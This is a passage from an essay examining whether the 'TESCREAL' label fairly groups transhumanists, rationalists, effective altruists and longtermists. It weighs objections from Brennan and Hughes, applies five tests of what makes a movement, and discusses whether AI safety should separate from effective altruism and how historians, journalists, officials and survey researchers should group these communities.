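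The number of people who count as TESCREALists depends heavily on the definition. The broad definition would include nearly all of the 46% of EA Survey respondents who endorsed a strong form of longtermism in 2022, because they are linked to both effective altruism and longtermism, while the strict definition might include none of them. A critic who counts people by the broad definition but describes them by the strict one will attribute transhumanist beliefs to many people who don't hold them.

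### Objections and answers

Brennan accepts that the concept helps to explain conversations in Silicon Valley. A medieval peasant who listened to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both want citizens to choose their leaders, allow people to criticise those in charge, and expect the same laws to apply to everyone. An interpreter could call these shared assumptions "liberal democracy". Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue about AI only because they agree on a good deal. Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it.

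The comparison helps Brennan less than it first seems to, because most Republicans and Democrats do believe in elections. The premises of a long-running conversation are often what most people in it believe. However, the AI debate is easier to join without accepting all of its premises. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is possible and dangerous can argue with Andreessen for years without wanting anyone to settle other star systems.

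Gebru has conceded part of Brennan's point. In a public conversation with Torres, whose transcript Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she said that the "real" part of the acronym (rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) "does not have to be transhumanist", although longtermists seemed to her very much like transhumanists. She thought all seven ideologies shared a utilitarian habit of maximising something. Torres replied that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but that a person could be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or a longtermist without being a utilitarian. Neither named a belief that every member of these communities must hold.

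Another objection is that people do not inherit the opinions of those who influenced their movement. *Against TESCREALISM* compares Torres's reasoning to calling someone a eugenicist because of a great-great-grandfather, and names MacAskill, Ord and Singer as founders of effective altruism who were not eugenicists. Gebru and Torres can answer that their case does not rest on ancestry alone, since they argue that the old attitudes persist. The two sides also disagree about Singer. Torres cites *Should the Baby Live?*, a 1980s book in which, Torres says, Singer endorsed infanticide for some disabled babies.

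Evidence of present attitudes is better than evidence of ancestry, because almost any view has some disreputable ancestors. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, traces the critics' talk of secular religion to Christian and political debates of the early and middle twentieth century. If questionable ancestry were enough to discredit an idea, that history would count against Gebru and Torres as well.

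Hughes, the sociologist who polled transhumanists in 2013, objects from the left. In the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", he and the researcher Eli Sennesh share some of the critics' anger at technology elites but argue that each philosophy on the list has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. They fear that condemning the whole list will discourage people on the left from thinking about new technologies at all. They were still making their case in late 2025 on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times?*, which also covered the limits of "bourgeois futurism".

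The charge of conspiracy theory is too strong, because most of the links that Gebru and Torres describe are public and their argument doesn't depend on a secret plan. The point about progressive transhumanists is harder to answer. Torres told Sirius that such people exist, including socialists and Mormons, but that Hughes's influence was minor beside Bostrom's. Torres added that the term is meant to capture a techno-utopian vision and "gesture at the worst aspects" of these movements. That is a reasonable way to name a danger, but if critics choose what belongs to TESCREALism partly because it is bad, they can't use its badness as evidence against everyone in the communities it came from.

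### Five tests of a movement

Torres sometimes calls TESCREAL a bundle of ideologies and sometimes a movement. Torres's encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL* dates the "movement" to the early 1990s. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes the acronym more modestly, as a name for "distinct but overlapping communities".

Scholars of social movements usually look for more than similar opinions. People who dislike traffic, for example, become a movement only when they organise. Five useful tests are whether people share beliefs, belong to the same groups, rely on the same organisations and money, see themselves as one movement, and act together.

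These communities share some beliefs, especially that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else. Transhumanism is not common to all of them, since at least 43% of EA Survey respondents prioritise AI without agreeing about digital minds. Torres nevertheless sees a shared goal even in groups that oppose each other. Effective accelerationists, who want rapid and unregulated AI development, said on an early website that they had "no affinity for biological humans". Torres told Religion News Service that effective altruists disagree with them mainly about timing, and that both want to settle space and build a civilisation across many galaxies.

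Treating these communities as one movement oversimplifies effective altruists' views. *Against TESCREALISM* cites Brian Tomasik, who mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering and opposes both settling space and creating digital minds. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to be about as transformative as the internet, while many AI safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal. This is hard to reconcile with Brennan's essay, in which Andreessen and Yudkowsky both assume that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan seems to have found less common ground between the two men in 2026 than in 2024.

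The proportion of members that rationalists and effective altruists share depends on which group is measured. About 28% of respondents to LessWrong's 2023 census called themselves effective altruists. If there were 3,000 rationalists and 30,000 effective altruists, that 28% would be 840 people, or less than 3% of effective altruists. A visitor to an effective altruist meeting might then meet no rationalists, even though effective altruists would be common at rationalist meetings. But meetings are not random samples, and the two groups mix much more in places like the San Francisco Bay Area.

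The links are closer among leaders, but they depend on very few people. On Globaia's list, only Bostrom and Yudkowsky connect the transhumanist ideologies with rationalism, effective altruism or longtermism. The list leaves out some connections, such as the article defending human enhancement that Ord wrote with Bostrom. Even so, a movement connected by so few people could split quickly if its members stopped listening to one or two of them.

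Shared organisational ties and funding are better evidence for a single network, at least among effective altruists, longtermists and AI safety researchers. Torres says Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism for many years. Gebru adds that members of the communities attend the same conferences. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Organisations that rely on one funder have a reason to avoid offending it, whatever their staff believe about posthumans.

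But a shared funder doesn't show that the recipients agree with each other. Open Philanthropy has supported charities for people alive today as well as work on the long-term future. The "tens of billions" that Gebru and Torres mention are also far more than the $336 million for AI safety. Much of the larger sum presumably went into companies, and an investor may back an AI company to get rich. Researchers could separate donations from investments and check who depends on whom. They would probably find a dense network around AI safety, with Andreessen's investments mostly outside it.

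Hardly anyone identifies with the whole TESCREAL bundle. Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a while, but Torres told Sirius that nobody else had really adopted the word. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. People do call themselves effective altruists or rationalists, and some are both.

The lack of a common name isn't decisive, because historians write about "neoliberals" even though few people accept that label. Torres also points out that others have noticed the same thing under different names. The writer Douglas Rushkoff calls it "the mindset", and the right-wing commentator Richard Hanania calls it the "tech right". This is some evidence of a real pattern. But Rushkoff was describing technology billionaires, and "tech right" doesn't fit well for a movement that includes effective altruists, 72% of whom are on the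 left or centre-left according to *Against TESCREALISM*.

Joint action is the test that the whole bundle fails most clearly. Yudkowsky wants governments to ban the technology that accelerationists want to build as fast as possible. Torres calls this a family dispute, and Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, compares the two sides to "sects or denominations". Catholics and Protestants belonged to one religion while they fought each other in the Thirty Years' War. A historian of Christianity has to cover both, but a diplomat in 1630 needed to treat them as separate movements.

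Effective altruists and AI safety researchers come much closer to passing all five tests, since they share members, employers, funders and campaigns. But even they disagree about what to do. Brennan described parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct", because some guests worked for AI companies and others thought those companies were making the danger worse.

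### Whether AI safety should leave effective altruism

Because effective altruists and AI safety researchers are so closely connected, some of them have argued about whether to separate. *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, an earlier post in the debate, very tentatively proposes that AI safety should grow among AI researchers while effective altruism grows in other causes. Effective altruists would then support AI safety roughly as they now support animal welfare, as a field with its own institutions.

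By 2025 some effective altruists thought that AI safety was separating from effective altruism on its own. In *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, Mjreard (2025) described a trend among people who believed that effective altruism had pointed them to the right problem and was no longer useful. Almost all of one effective altruist retreat dealt with technical AI safety and AI policy. When someone gave a short talk there on "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), most people nodded without engaging and a few were mildly offended. Mjreard saw this as a loss, because attendees had once been expected to ask hard questions about which interventions worked best.

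The case for separating AI safety from effective altruism is partly practical. AI safety groups with their own conferences and university societies could recruit people who would never join effective altruism, such as conservatives or trade unionists. They could also build alliances without defending everything effective altruists have said about animals or the far future. But people who came to AI safety through effective altruist reasoning may see no reason to leave effective altruism, and separate meetings would give people with different priorities fewer chances to challenge each other.

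Two prominent members of the movement argued against letting it fade. Koehler (2025) wrote in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* that the web team at 80,000 Hours should keep teaching ideas that have been central to effective altruism, although the organisation now focuses on AI. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill rejected both a slow decline and a return to global health and animal welfare. He proposed that effective altruists help the whole transition to a world with AGI go well, including by working on neglected subjects such as the welfare of AI systems, AI persuasion, the concentration of power and the governance of space.

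MacAskill's plan could make the critics' grouping of these communities look more accurate, because transhumanists have also long discussed digital minds and settling space. But this overlap would be poor evidence of shared hopes, since people who oppose creating digital minds may also study AI welfare.

A separation would also change survey results even if nobody changed their mind. If 70 out of 100 effective altruists prioritise AI and 30 of them leave to form their own movement, the share who prioritise AI falls from 70% to 57% (40 of the 70 who remain). A journalist might report that effective altruists were losing interest in AI while the people who cared most about it were founding new organisations.

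### Labels in business and politics

Torres calls Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, "essentially an EA company". Religion News Service reports that many of its founders and some of its early backers had ties to effective altruism, and that Karnofsky joined it in 2025. This is good evidence about the company's origins and connections. It is weaker evidence about its employees, who may have joined for the salary or the research. It also does not show that effective altruists as a group support the company, and some of them think it adds to the risk from advanced AI.

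Gebru and Torres argue that companies trying to build AGI call themselves "AI safety" organisations, and so appear to protect humanity while they release unsafe products and gather power. The phrase can cover both a laboratory that builds the most capable systems and a campaigner who wants to close it, so it helps to ask what someone who works "in AI safety" does.

Officials use the labels to attack different people. The Trump administration has accused effective altruists of spreading "doom", which makes them sound like opponents of AI, while Hawley applies the word "transhumanist" to the goals of the people who build it. A listener who thought both words named the same movement would conclude that it was trying both to stop AI and to build it as fast as possible. Gebru and Torres can explain that contradiction because they think the bundle includes both sides, but here it arises because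 the officials have different targets.

### Choosing a grouping for a purpose

A historian of ideas has the best reason to treat the communities together, because the same people and arguments keep reappearing in their history. Torres compares them to towns that have spread into each other until nobody can find the borders. The historian's typical mistake is to work backwards from today's AI companies and include only what led to them. Such a history would omit Hughes's left-wing transhumanists and make the work on global poverty look like a prelude to AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, leading AI researchers who Gebru says were outside the bundle for decades, would also be hard to place in it. A historian could catch the mistake by starting in 1990 and following every branch forward, including those that came to nothing.

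Journalists describing a person need a much narrower grouping, and their main risk is implying guilt by association. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Religion News Service reports that the suspect had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. Andreessen blamed "an apocalypse cult" for the violence of its followers, though Yudkowsky had denounced the attack. The suspect's reported words don't show that he was an effective altruist or a transhumanist. A careful journalist would use labels that people accept for themselves, report their stated beliefs, and mention an employer or funder only as a financial tie. If asking the person one question would change the description, the journalist should ask it before publishing.

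An official weighing expert advice should care less about what the experts hope for than about whether they reached their conclusions separately. The danger is counting one opinion many times. If *n* experts are equally reliable and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, their combined judgement is worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent opinions. Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth about five independent ones, but if the correlation is 0.5 they are worth fewer than two. Common teachers, funders and reading lists all tend to raise the correlation, so for this purpose it makes sense to group AI safety researchers who have them in common, even if none is a transhumanist.

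The official should apply the same rule to experts who think the danger is small, since ten employees of AI companies may also share a source of income and a set of assumptions. Bengio is a harder case. Gebru says he became alarmed after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which she takes as a sign of something like religious conversion. But scientists also change their minds because of good arguments. The official could learn more by asking Bengio for his reasons and having a specialist with no ties to him or Tegmark assess them.

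A survey to find out whether these communities form a bundle should not assume the answer. The easiest mistake is to choose respondents by the beliefs under study. Suppose that 30% of the public fear AI, 30% favour radical enhancement, and the two beliefs are unrelated. Out of every 100 people, 9 hold both, 21 only fear AI, and 21 only favour enhancement. A researcher who recruits people with at least one of the beliefs will find that 30% of those who fear AI favour enhancement, compared with 100% of those who don't fear it. Fearing AI would then seem to make people less likely to be transhumanists. Recruiting only people who hold at least two TESCREAL beliefs would instead make the beliefs seem to go together, because everyone in the sample would hold several of them. The researcher can avoid both errors by sampling each community and the general public without regard to belief, and recording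 membership separately from opinions.
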